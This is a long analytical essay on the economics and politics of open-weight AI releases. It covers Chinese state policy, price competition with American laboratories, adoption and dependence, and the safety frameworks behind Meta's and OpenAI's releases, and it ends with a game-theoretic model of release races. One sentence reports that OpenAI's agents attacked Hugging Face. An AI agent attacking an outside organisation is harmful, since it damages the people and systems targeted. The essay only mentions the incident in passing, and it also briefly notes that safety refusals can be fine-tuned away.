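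These domestic aims are a strong reason to publish good, cheap models, but they don't seem to require publishing the ones that would cross a dangerous-capability threshold. A factory doesn't need software that can break into a hardened browser, and Huawei can tune its chips on a slightly older model. If Beijing kept one flagship private and let companies publish the rest, it would keep most of the domestic benefits.

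### Paying, praising and permitting

A state that wants open models can pay companies to publish them, praise those that do, or not interfere. A subsidy raises a company's gain from publishing, the G in the inequality G > s × H, only if the company has to publish to receive it.

ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese officials had started writing "open source" into policy documents but that money to support it "hasn't materialized". It said the state cares about hardware, and has invested heavily in chips but only begun to help laboratories. It considered it very unlikely that the state would spend the billions needed to subsidise open models.

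Funding for technology in general is easier to find. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, also writing for DigiChina, reports that some large Chinese banks were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Lending to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. This lending is compatible with ChinaTalk's argument, since a bank will lend to a company with closed models on the same terms, or possibly better ones if those models earn more.

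The state-backed AI fund's later purchase of a stake in DeepSeek is the best evidence against ChinaTalk's argument, because it put public money into a laboratory known for publishing its models. But the fund would still own its shares if DeepSeek stopped publishing, and could even profit from the change.

ChinaTalk also expected the shortage of money to push the leading laboratories towards closed models, and Alibaba and Z.ai had both just announced some. That prediction looks too strong, because within about four months Moonshot had published Kimi K3 and Alibaba had published Qwen3.8-Max. They apparently did so without any subsidy, so their commercial reasons seem to have been enough.

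ChinaTalk is probably wrong on a smaller point, that the five-year plan's line about open source has no connection to AI. In the EUCLERA translation, that line is in a chapter that opens with the AI Plus initiative, and the box on AI Plus mentions open source again. The drafters seem to have had AI in mind, though this doesn't mean the line offers open source any more support.

Xi's praise for open source can be useful even when no funding follows. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that people throughout the Chinese system quote Xi to advance their own goals, including in regulatory disputes and grant applications. A Moonshot executive can now quote the line about open source to a nervous official, although the official can respond with the next paragraph, where Xi calls for AI to be "secure and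 controllable".

Some journalists reported only the first half. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described the speech as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models. Sheehan found the speech less dramatic. A 2023 Chinese government initiative contained a very similar line, and he would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open models, since they are its best selling point with other countries. Webster traces the wording to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models in their current form. He thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

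Sheehan and Webster have the better reading. Xi gave open source one line and returned to the danger of losing control in his closing remarks. He also closed with a Chinese saying about wise people adapting to circumstances, which Sheehan tentatively takes as a hint that the current approach could change. Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, gives Xi's support more weight, as a notable sign that China isn't ready to abandon open source because the popularity of its models abroad is too valuable. But she expects stricter rules on what companies may release.

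Beijing permits closed models too. Tencent sells access to its flagship Hunyuan models through its own cloud, and Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed while publishing older versions, according to ChinaTalk. Neither company seems to have suffered for it. On open releases, Webster argues that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

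The evidence is therefore consistent with the Chinese government praising and permitting open models, but funding AI whether or not the weights are public. A company that stopped releasing its flagship model's weights might disappoint some officials, but it wouldn't have to give back a subsidy. A company that wants to keep publishing needs Beijing's tolerance rather than its money, and officials could withdraw that tolerance much faster than they could dismantle a funding programme with staff, budgets and recipients who would fight for it.

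### What the texts tell developers about dangerous models

Xi's speech, the governance action plan, the AI Plus opinions and the five-year plan's passages on open source do not tell developers to publish a model regardless of the risk. They usually mention security soon after openness. Another directive, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (in CSET's translation), sets the goal of a world-leading open-source ecosystem and calls for stronger safety and security governance in the same sentence.

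But the texts don't say when developers should stop releasing weights. The State Council lists the risks of AI models as opacity, a tendency to make things up and algorithmic bias. The five-year plan's section on regulation calls for security assessments, monitoring and emergency response, and singles out deepfakes, data abuse and breaches of privacy. Xi mentions "malicious use" without giving examples. These passages show that the government cares about security, but not whether a developer may publish the weights of a model that can find zero-day exploits or help someone make a pathogen.

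Chinese officials use the word "control" in several senses, so the word alone doesn't show which risks they have in mind. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s "controllable" AI mostly meant technology under the state's control. The term can now also refer to human control over machines or to industrial control. Xi's phrase "loss of control" sounds closer to the fears of Western safety researchers. In the DigiChina collection on his speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but says it is still unclear whether China's leaders share those researchers' worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

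Official concern does seem to be growing. A week before the conference, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats the remark as an escalation. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, recalls that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in passing. She thinks they took the danger less seriously while Chinese models were far behind. Sheehan quotes a 2025 Chinese safety framework, which states that misuse of AI could lead to "even catastrophic risks".

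This concern may not produce a rule before the first dangerous release. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points out in DigiChina that the five-year plan endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries, in which officials let a new technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete problem appears. She writes that they have taken a similar approach to generative AI. This works reasonably well for a chatbot, because a regulator can order the company to switch it off. Once a model's weights have been published, an order could only stop the next release.

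## Open models as a tool of influence and price competition between states

Observers say China's free models lower the prices American laboratories can charge, which leaves less profit to fund the next American model. They also say the models lead foreign companies and governments to build on Chinese technology, and perhaps to depend on it. The models can push prices down without creating that dependence, since a customer who switches to DeepSeek to save money may leave when a competitor is cheaper.

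### How a free model caps a rival's price

If an open model costs *p* and a closed one is worth *v* more to a customer, the closed model's developer can charge that customer at most *p* + *v*. Publishing the weights lowers *p*, because any cloud company can then sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Each improvement in the open model lowers *v*.

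On 13 August 2026, 吕 compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro, officially released that day, with Grok 4.6, a new closed model from xAI. Both ranked among the world's best models in third-party tests. DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million output tokens, roughly a seventh of xAI's $6. A buyer who considered only price and quality would choose Grok only if its output seemed worth at least $5.13 more per million tokens.

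The comparison was out of date within four days. DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, so Grok's premium fell to $2.04 at peak hours and $4.02 otherwise. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports that some of DeepSeek's other rates rose much more, by up to 1,100%. The steepest increase was for cached input, which is text the server has already processed. Software agents use a lot of it because they send the same long instructions repeatedly.

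Willison (2026) confirmed in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that DeepSeek had put the weights on Hugging Face, so other hosts could have kept the old price. But Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page lists the same two rates as DeepSeek, $3.96 for immediate answers and $1.98 for work that can wait. Either those rates are close to the cost of running a 1.7-trillion-parameter model, or Doubleword saw no need to charge less.

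Prices per token can also mislead, since some models use far more tokens than others for the same task. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, instead measured the cost of completing a complex task. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026), the task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The "death zone" is the part of a price and quality chart where a model costs more than DeepSeek's but is no better, or costs the same but is worse. Fable is much more capable than V4 Flash, so the hundredfold difference matters only for work that V4 Flash can do.

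### What happened to American prices

OpenAI cut the prices of two of its three GPT-5.6 models on 30 July, only three weeks after introducing them.

| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | Closed | $6 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (middle) | Closed | $15 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (strongest) | Closed | $30 | $30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.28 | $1.32 at peak, $0.66 otherwise |
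| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $0.87 | $3.96 at peak, $1.98 otherwise |

The pattern fits the argument about margins quite well. OpenAI cut prices most where cheap open models could replace its own. It initially left the price of its strongest model unchanged, but by September Sol was also cheaper, at $20, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*. Forkast reported that Anthropic had planned to raise the output price of its mid-range Sonnet 5 from $10 to $15 after 31 August. Anthropic dropped the plan, according to Liu (2026) in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

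OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) credits efficiency for the price cuts and doesn't mention rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that deployment costs fell by 20% and token generation became more than 15% faster. Those gains could cover Terra's 20% price cut, but not Luna's 80% cut unless Luna had other savings or a very wide margin to begin with, so competition was probably part of the reason.

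Some of that competition came from American companies. The new price put Luna below Google's cheapest comparable model, and Microsoft was advertising its own models as cheaper alternatives. 吕 cites an index by the research firm Silicon Data in which closed-model prices fell from $3.07 per million tokens, and attributes the fall mainly to a price war among OpenAI, Google and other large companies. The cost of using open models rose from $0.66 in the same index, probably because buyers moved to larger open models. 吕 attributes the rise to heavier use, but that alone wouldn't raise a price per token.

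By late August, the prices of American and Chinese models overlapped. Luna cost less per output token than DeepSeek's V4 Flash at peak hours, and Sonnet 5 at $10 was cheaper than Moonshot's Kimi K3 at $15. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". DeepSeek quadrupled its prices while its American rivals were cutting theirs, so it is unlikely that it was trying to bankrupt them.

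### Revenue can grow while margins shrink

American AI companies' revenue kept growing during this period. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Mid-August reports put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion, and six weeks later Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion. The two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing, and the Axios report relies on unnamed sources, but none of these reports suggests that either company is shrinking.

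Revenue growth is weaker evidence against the margin argument than it looks. Suppose a laboratory sells 100 units of work at $10 each, and each unit costs $4 to provide. It takes in $1,000 and keeps $600. If a free competitor forces the price down to $6, the laboratory must sell 300 units to keep the same $600, and it then takes in $1,800. Its revenue has risen by 80%, but it has no more money than before to train its next model.

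Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.ai sells services based on open models, told the Los Angeles Times that without Chinese competition OpenAI and Anthropic "would be laughing all the way to the bank". He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right that they would earn more. Both companies plan to list their shares at valuations of at least $1 trillion, which depend on high margins for years. 吕 adds that strong open models reduce both closed laboratories' current profits and what investors will pay for a share of their future profits.

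Customers mostly seem to be dividing their work between suppliers, not abandoning the American ones. Liu describes Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), Cursor calculated that building a web browser from scratch would have cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but cost $1,339 when the work was divided between Cursor's own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it had reason to choose a flattering example.

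If many customers do the same, American laboratories will lose the easy work and keep the hard work, for which customers have fewer alternatives and will pay more. Chinese models would then reduce American profits without eliminating them.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Figures for downloads of Chinese open models depend heavily on what people count, and the three given here can't all measure the same thing. The ATOM project, which promotes American open models, found that total downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face overtook those of American models in August 2025. Luong (2026) cites this count in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. 吕 cites Hugging Face's own report from spring 2026, which gives Chinese models 41% of downloads, ahead of American ones for the first time. Thorbecke writes in *Why China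 can't quit 'open' AI* that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than half of worldwide downloads of open models in April 2026.

None of them measures the number of users. An automated system may download the same file each time it restarts, while a company can download a model once and serve a million people. The most downloaded model in Luong's sample from November and December 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from Qwen.

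Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, were Chinese, but Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Visits to chatbot websites favour the United States even more. RAND researchers cited by Luong found that American models received 93% of visits worldwide in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Those counts are old, and they exclude people who use a Chinese model inside another company's product.

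The best-known estimate of Chinese open models' use among American start-ups is 80%, from a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Luong applies the figure to all American start-ups, but Thorbecke applies it only to companies that pitch to the firm and already use open models. If a quarter of all companies pitching to the firm used open models (a hypothetical share), Thorbecke's reading would mean that 20% of all those pitching used Chinese ones. Thorbecke's reading is safer because a venture capitalist knows the companies that pitch to him better than he knows start-ups nationwide.

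Individual cases of adoption are more certain. In March 2026, after long speculation, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built partly on Kimi K2.5. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, according to Luong, and Thorbecke writes that Qwen models power some of the Singapore government's AI work. This is notable because Singapore has close ties with the United States and could afford American models.

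### The Commission's two feedback loops

Luong argues that adoption strengthens China through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a lab publishes a cheap model, outsiders adapt it, and the lab and its competitors learn from the adaptations and publish better models, which attract more outsiders. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen. A new company can also build on someone else's model without paying to train its own.

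In the physical loop, companies improve open models with data from factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer, for example, adapts a small open model to inspect its products, then improves it with the new examples its cameras collect. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI-assisted inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. American chip controls do little to stop this because the models are small. She cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less than the largest ones.

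Both loops need information to get back to the people who build the next model, and publishing weights doesn't provide any. Factories that run Qwen on their own machines can keep their data to themselves, and many will, because the data show how they work. Luong quotes a founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Alibaba can see what foreign developers publish on Hugging Face, but so can its American competitors.

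The physical loop seems more important for China, and it depends less on foreign users. A factory in Guangdong could still improve its inspection model even if no one abroad used Qwen.

### Whether downloaded weights create dependence

Luong warns that American reliance on Chinese base models is "creating long-term dependency". But the supplier cannot raise the price of weights a customer has already downloaded or cut off access to them, which makes the dependency less serious.

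Closed models give the supplier much more power than open ones do. Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who reached Claude through a virtual private network and an intermediary. Anthropic kept blocking his accounts, so he switched to OpenAI's Codex. If he had been using downloaded weights, nobody could have blocked him.

Switching is also easy for many API users. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, Willison (2026) moved a demonstration site from Google's model to Luna the same day. DeepSeek encourages switching. Its *Models & Pricing* page lists connections in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a customer can often keep the same software and move to or from DeepSeek by changing little more than a web address and a model name.

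A large company has more to redo if it switches models, because it may have adapted its current one to its own work, tested it for months and trained staff around its quirks. It can reuse most of the examples it collected, but it has to train and test the new model. If switching costs $200,000 and saves $50,000 a year, the company will stay for some time. This is lock-in, but DeepSeek or Alibaba can't easily use it to charge more when other hosts sell access to the same weights.

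Dependence is more likely in what surrounds the model:

- **Updates.** A company that wants the next version needs the developer to publish it. Alibaba published the weights of its WAN 2.1 and 2.2 video models but not of WAN 2.5, according to Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*. More than 100 developers backed a request for them and, as of April, got nothing. They still had WAN 2.2, which was getting older.
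- **Licences.** Moonshot can set stricter terms for its next model than it did for K3, but K3's existing users keep the terms they accepted.
- **Cloud services.** A customer who runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud also stores data there and builds on its other services. Moving all of that is harder than replacing a model, though a customer can avoid the problem by running Qwen on Amazon's servers from the start.
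- **Chips and programming tools.** A country that bought Huawei chips and wrote its software for them would find it expensive to leave. Luong lists Chinese alternatives to American programming tools, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. Yet foreigners mostly get Chinese weights from Hugging Face, an American platform, and can run them on American chips, so downloading a Chinese model doesn't commit them to Chinese hardware.

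China's influence over technical standards is harder to judge. DeepSeek's R1 popularized activating only part of a large model at a time and having the model reason in steps before answering. Luong says leading models everywhere now use both techniques. Their spread is a form of influence, but an American laboratory can use them without China's permission. China would gain more lasting power if other countries designed their security tests or data formats around Chinese models, which Luong presents as a possibility.

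A frozen model can still carry some Chinese influence. It may avoid topics that Beijing censors. Luong also cites American government tests that found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Users can test for such problems and try to train them away, but many small companies won't bother, and their customers may never learn which model a product uses.

### What Beijing is known to want

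Chinese leaders have said openly that they want other countries to use Chinese technology. Luong quotes Premier Li Qiang as saying in 2025 that China was "willing to share indigenous technologies and innovation scenarios with the world". Xi has also promised training places and AI centres for developing countries. These statements suggest that Beijing wants prestige and goodwill from open models.

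Luong goes further, writing that the government aims to make Chinese models the industry standard. She says China has a long record of using open technology to make other countries dependent on it, but most of her examples show China trying to end its own dependence. The government paid for Red Flag Linux in the early 2000s to replace Microsoft Windows, and Huawei contributed to OpenHarmony to displace Google's Android. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* leans towards necessity, attributing China's focus on spreading cheap models largely to American export controls.

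There is even less evidence that Beijing set out to damage American profits. Thorbecke writes that free models "served a strategic purpose" by weakening the advantage American companies are buying with their infrastructure spending, but she is describing an effect and doesn't cite an official who planned it. Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese companies were stuck in "a brutal price war" at home and were putting market share ahead of profit. That would produce the same low prices abroad without a government order.

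Luong reports that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing open-source AI, which slightly weakens ChinaTalk's claim that such funding never arrived. Millions are useful to a university group but would cover little of the cost of a flagship model. Luong also reports subsidies for using models through APIs, but these can help closed models as much as open ones.

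Now that the effects are visible, the Chinese government could come to value an advantage it did not plan. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said in August that the new models would make Xi feel he had more leverage at his September meeting with Trump.

### Whether a slightly weaker model would do

A model just below a dangerous-capability threshold is enough to undercut American prices today. Most customers don't pay OpenAI or Anthropic to find zero-day exploits, and both companies restrict their most dangerous functions to vetted users. A Chinese company can compete for ordinary work without offering those functions. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% while the best open models were still below OpenAI's "Critical" level, as far as anyone has shown.

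This may not last, because writing software and breaking into it draw on many of the same skills. If open developers stopped at a fixed level while closed models kept improving, *v* would grow every year and American laboratories could charge more for their best models. Chinese companies would keep the routine work but lose any influence over the most profitable part of the market. A state that cared enough about that part would have a reason to cross the threshold.

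A state or company can undercut competitors without publishing a model's weights, by selling access to a closed model cheaply. ByteDance keeps its leading models closed, and Lea says the company has offered "a 99% discount to prevailing market rates". Publishing the weights mainly helps a Chinese developer reach buyers who refuse to send their data to a Chinese server.

Influence is a weaker reason to cross a threshold, because developers have mostly adapted small models. Prestige does depend on the flagship model, since newspapers report which model tops the rankings, but a model can top a web design ranking without coming near CB-2.

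Cyber defence is the main exception. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has vetted, so a government that OpenAI turned away would be grateful for a Chinese equivalent. But Beijing could offer the model to that government privately, on servers that Chinese engineers control, and threaten to withdraw it later. Publishing the weights would give the model to everyone, including China's opponents, and Beijing could no longer withdraw it.

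## Why American firms and officials also push for open weights

In the United States, support for open weights comes from officials who want American models to spread and from companies that profit when models are cheap. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, argued that open models could become global standards in parts of business and academic research and therefore had geostrategic value. The plan left each release decision to the developer but asked the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

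A year later, Washington was considering restrictions on Kimi K3 and other Chinese models, according to AGI's *Che cosa ha scritto il Ceo di Nvidia, Jensen Huang* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of American technology. One complaint is about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Sanctions for theft would depend on how a company built its model, not on what the model can do, so they could penalize the developer of a harmless Chinese model without restricting a dangerous American one.

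The government also runs voluntary safety tests for models with sophisticated hacking abilities, under an executive order from June 2026. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes this as an exemption for Chinese models, while CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that it covers open-weight models in general. Washington could hardly have made a Chinese developer such as Moonshot take a voluntary test anyway. But if CNA's broader account is right, American developers can also skip the test when they release open-weight models, even though those releases can't be reversed.

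Officials disagree about regulation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants to support American open models and says any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Neither position amounts to a rule against publishing a model above a dangerous-capability threshold.

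### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that OpenAI released them partly because the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models. OpenAI probably gave up little by releasing gpt-oss, because its stronger models stayed closed and the open models could reach customers who wouldn't send their data to OpenAI's servers.

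OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which it trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than those already available, open or closed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that this standard shifts as available models become more capable, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

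Small increases in danger can add up when each release is judged against the best model already available. For illustration, if every developer accepts a model that is 5% more dangerous than that one, the fifteenth release will be 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1 times as dangerous as the original, although no single step looked large. Real danger is harder to measure than this. Comparing open models with closed ones loosens the standard further, because a closed model of equal ability still has filters on its server.

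### Nvidia's letter and who signed it

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models. Shivam reports that Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and in March 2026 formed a coalition with Mistral AI, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab to develop open frontier models. Closed laboratories buy Nvidia's chips too, but they are few and large, so they can demand discounts or design their own chips, as Google does. The thousands of smaller buyers that could run open models have less bargaining power.

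On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The split follows business interests closely. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued that open models would help their customers control costs, while the three companies that didn't sign earn money from closed models.

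The letter urges lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Barchart's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Makes First Ever X Post*, it concedes that developers lose direct control of a model after releasing it, but argues that openness lets more researchers find and fix weaknesses, as it has with open-source software.

That comparison doesn't work well for dangerous capabilities. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, the people who run it install the fix because they want it. Someone who downloads a model to break into computers wants the dangerous capability, so they won't replace the model with a safer version.

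The argument that defenders need open weights is stronger. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the site had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Companies with closed models could solve much of this problem by vetting more defenders and giving them access in advance. Until they do, organisations facing attack have a good reason to keep a capable open model on their own machines.

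### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

For years, Meta was the best-known American publisher of model weights. It released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the Llama models passed 600 million downloads, according to 吕. Mark Zuckerberg argued then that Meta could afford to give the models away because it didn't depend on selling access to them. Most of its income comes from advertising.

Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open (Fortune, 2025). Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first AI model without open weights. It scored 52 on an independent index where the larger Llama 4 model had scored 18. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggests a financial motive, since Meta's enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s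 6500-word vision* also says Meta wanted proprietary models it could charge for. Safety and revenue were both reasons to close the model, so it's hard to tell how much either mattered.

Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and promised the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, but by then it had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta's current policy is therefore to publish strong models but sell access to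 its most advanced ones.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. It runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits within the two computers' combined maximum of 1,024 gigabytes. Hardware is therefore a much weaker barrier to misuse of Muse Spark Open than of Kimi K3, which needs about fifteen data-centre chips.

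### What Meta disclosed about safety

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Before applying safeguards, Meta rates a model "High" if deploying it could substantially contribute to a route to catastrophe in one of these areas. It may deploy such a model only if it then finds that safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

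For an open model, the risk rating before safety training matters most. If Muse Spark Open was rated Moderate or lower at that stage, Meta doesn't need the model's refusals to hold. If it was rated High and safety training brought the risk down, anyone who fine-tunes the refusals away could bring it back up. The release announcement doesn't give the rating from before or after safety training. Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged the original Muse Spark acceptable for use within Meta's own service, but that is weaker evidence about a model outside Meta's control.

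For several cyber risks, Meta's framework is stricter than the comparison OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Meta asks whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without any frontier AI, and that baseline doesn't rise when a competitor publishes a more dangerous model. The "Critical" level is less clear. A model can reach it if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a developer could argue that its model no longer does so once another model can do the same.

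Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This would make the decision somewhat more independent of the people who built the model, but the directors answer to shareholders, and Zuckerberg controls most of their votes.

### Zuckerberg's case for spreading capability

Zuckerberg set out his reasons in a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", on the day Meta released Glimmer. He argues that a few laboratories shouldn't control superintelligence, and that a balance of power favouring ordinary people is the best foundation for dealing with safety risks. He calls it "inherently problematic" to claim that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe (Business Standard, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*).

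He is right that a company with the only copy of a very powerful system could use it against competitors, customers or a government, and outsiders might not find out in time. Regulators and courts can restrain such a company, but they can do so more easily when it has competitors of similar strength.

But the essay's argument doesn't show that it's safe to publish a model above a threshold. Concentration and misuse are separate risks, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose five laboratories hold a dangerous model and each has a 1% chance of abusing it catastrophically. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If 100,000 people download the model instead, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result, so anyone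 deciding whether to release a model has to estimate both risks first.

A balance of power protects people only if defenders can keep up with attackers. Defenders with a good model can find and fix software flaws, though many organisations are slow to install the fixes. They can't quickly protect people against a new pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months even if an AI designs it in a day.

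To address the cyber risk, Zuckerberg would give the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and repair weaknesses, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. But he doesn't want this to delay public release. Early access helps only if defenders have time to finish the repairs, so past a dangerous-capability threshold, repairing weaknesses and releasing without delay will sometimes conflict.

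Competition among companies selling closed models can also spread access without anyone publishing weights, and governments can require those companies to serve customers on fair terms. These measures leave the companies with more power than Zuckerberg would like, but the companies can still cut off an attacker.

### "If we do not publish, China's models become the standard"

Zuckerberg adds that restricting open models would hand China an advantage. He warns that falling behind could be a larger and longer-lasting security problem than individual AI risks, Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports. As a reason to cross a threshold, the argument needs all of these premises:

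1. Without a good American open model, users will choose a Chinese one over a closed American one.
2. That choice gives China lasting influence or income.
3. An American release would win many of those users back.
4. A model below the threshold wouldn't be good enough to do this.
5. The loss to the United States would be worse than the harm from publishing.

The first claim has decent evidence. American companies such as Airbnb already use Chinese open models, and the research firm Counterpoint, which 吕 cites, expects more developers to turn to them if Western companies build only closed systems. The second claim is weaker, since a company can stop using downloaded weights when something better appears.

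Muse Spark Open is an early test of the third argument. It scored 76.4 on one coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better on a test of choosing and using tools, according to Arab48 (2026). Releasing a model doesn't make it the standard if a Chinese one is better at the work people want done. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open too and sees that as a good outcome, but helping them makes publishing weights a poor way to stay ahead of them.

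The fourth premise is the hardest to defend today, because a model just below the threshold can still compete for most ordinary work. Officials could therefore accept the argument about Chinese competition and still ask developers not to release open weights for models past the threshold.

If both countries nevertheless believe all five premises, they can push each other past a limit that both would prefer to keep. Suppose that when only one country publishes a dangerous model, it gains 4 units from wider adoption and the other loses 4. The first release does 2 units of expected harm to each country, because attackers anywhere can use the model, and a second release does 1 more unit of harm to each. If both publish, the adoption effects cancel out.

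| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −6, China +2 |
| **US publishes** | US +2, China −6 | US −3, China −3 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by publishing whatever China does. It gets +2 instead of 0 if China withholds its models, and −3 instead of −6 if China publishes them. China faces the same choice, so both publish and get −3, although both would get 0 if neither published.

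With a more dangerous model, the first release might harm each country by 5 units instead of 2. Publishing alone would then yield −1, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. A country that expects its rival to publish will still publish, because −6 is better than −9. In this case, credible assurances between the two governments could prevent both releases, whereas in the original example each would still be tempted to cheat.

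The result also depends on how much adoption is worth. With the original harms, if adoption is worth less than 1 unit, each country does better by holding back, regardless of what the other does. People who exaggerate the influence that comes with downloads therefore make a dangerous release more likely.

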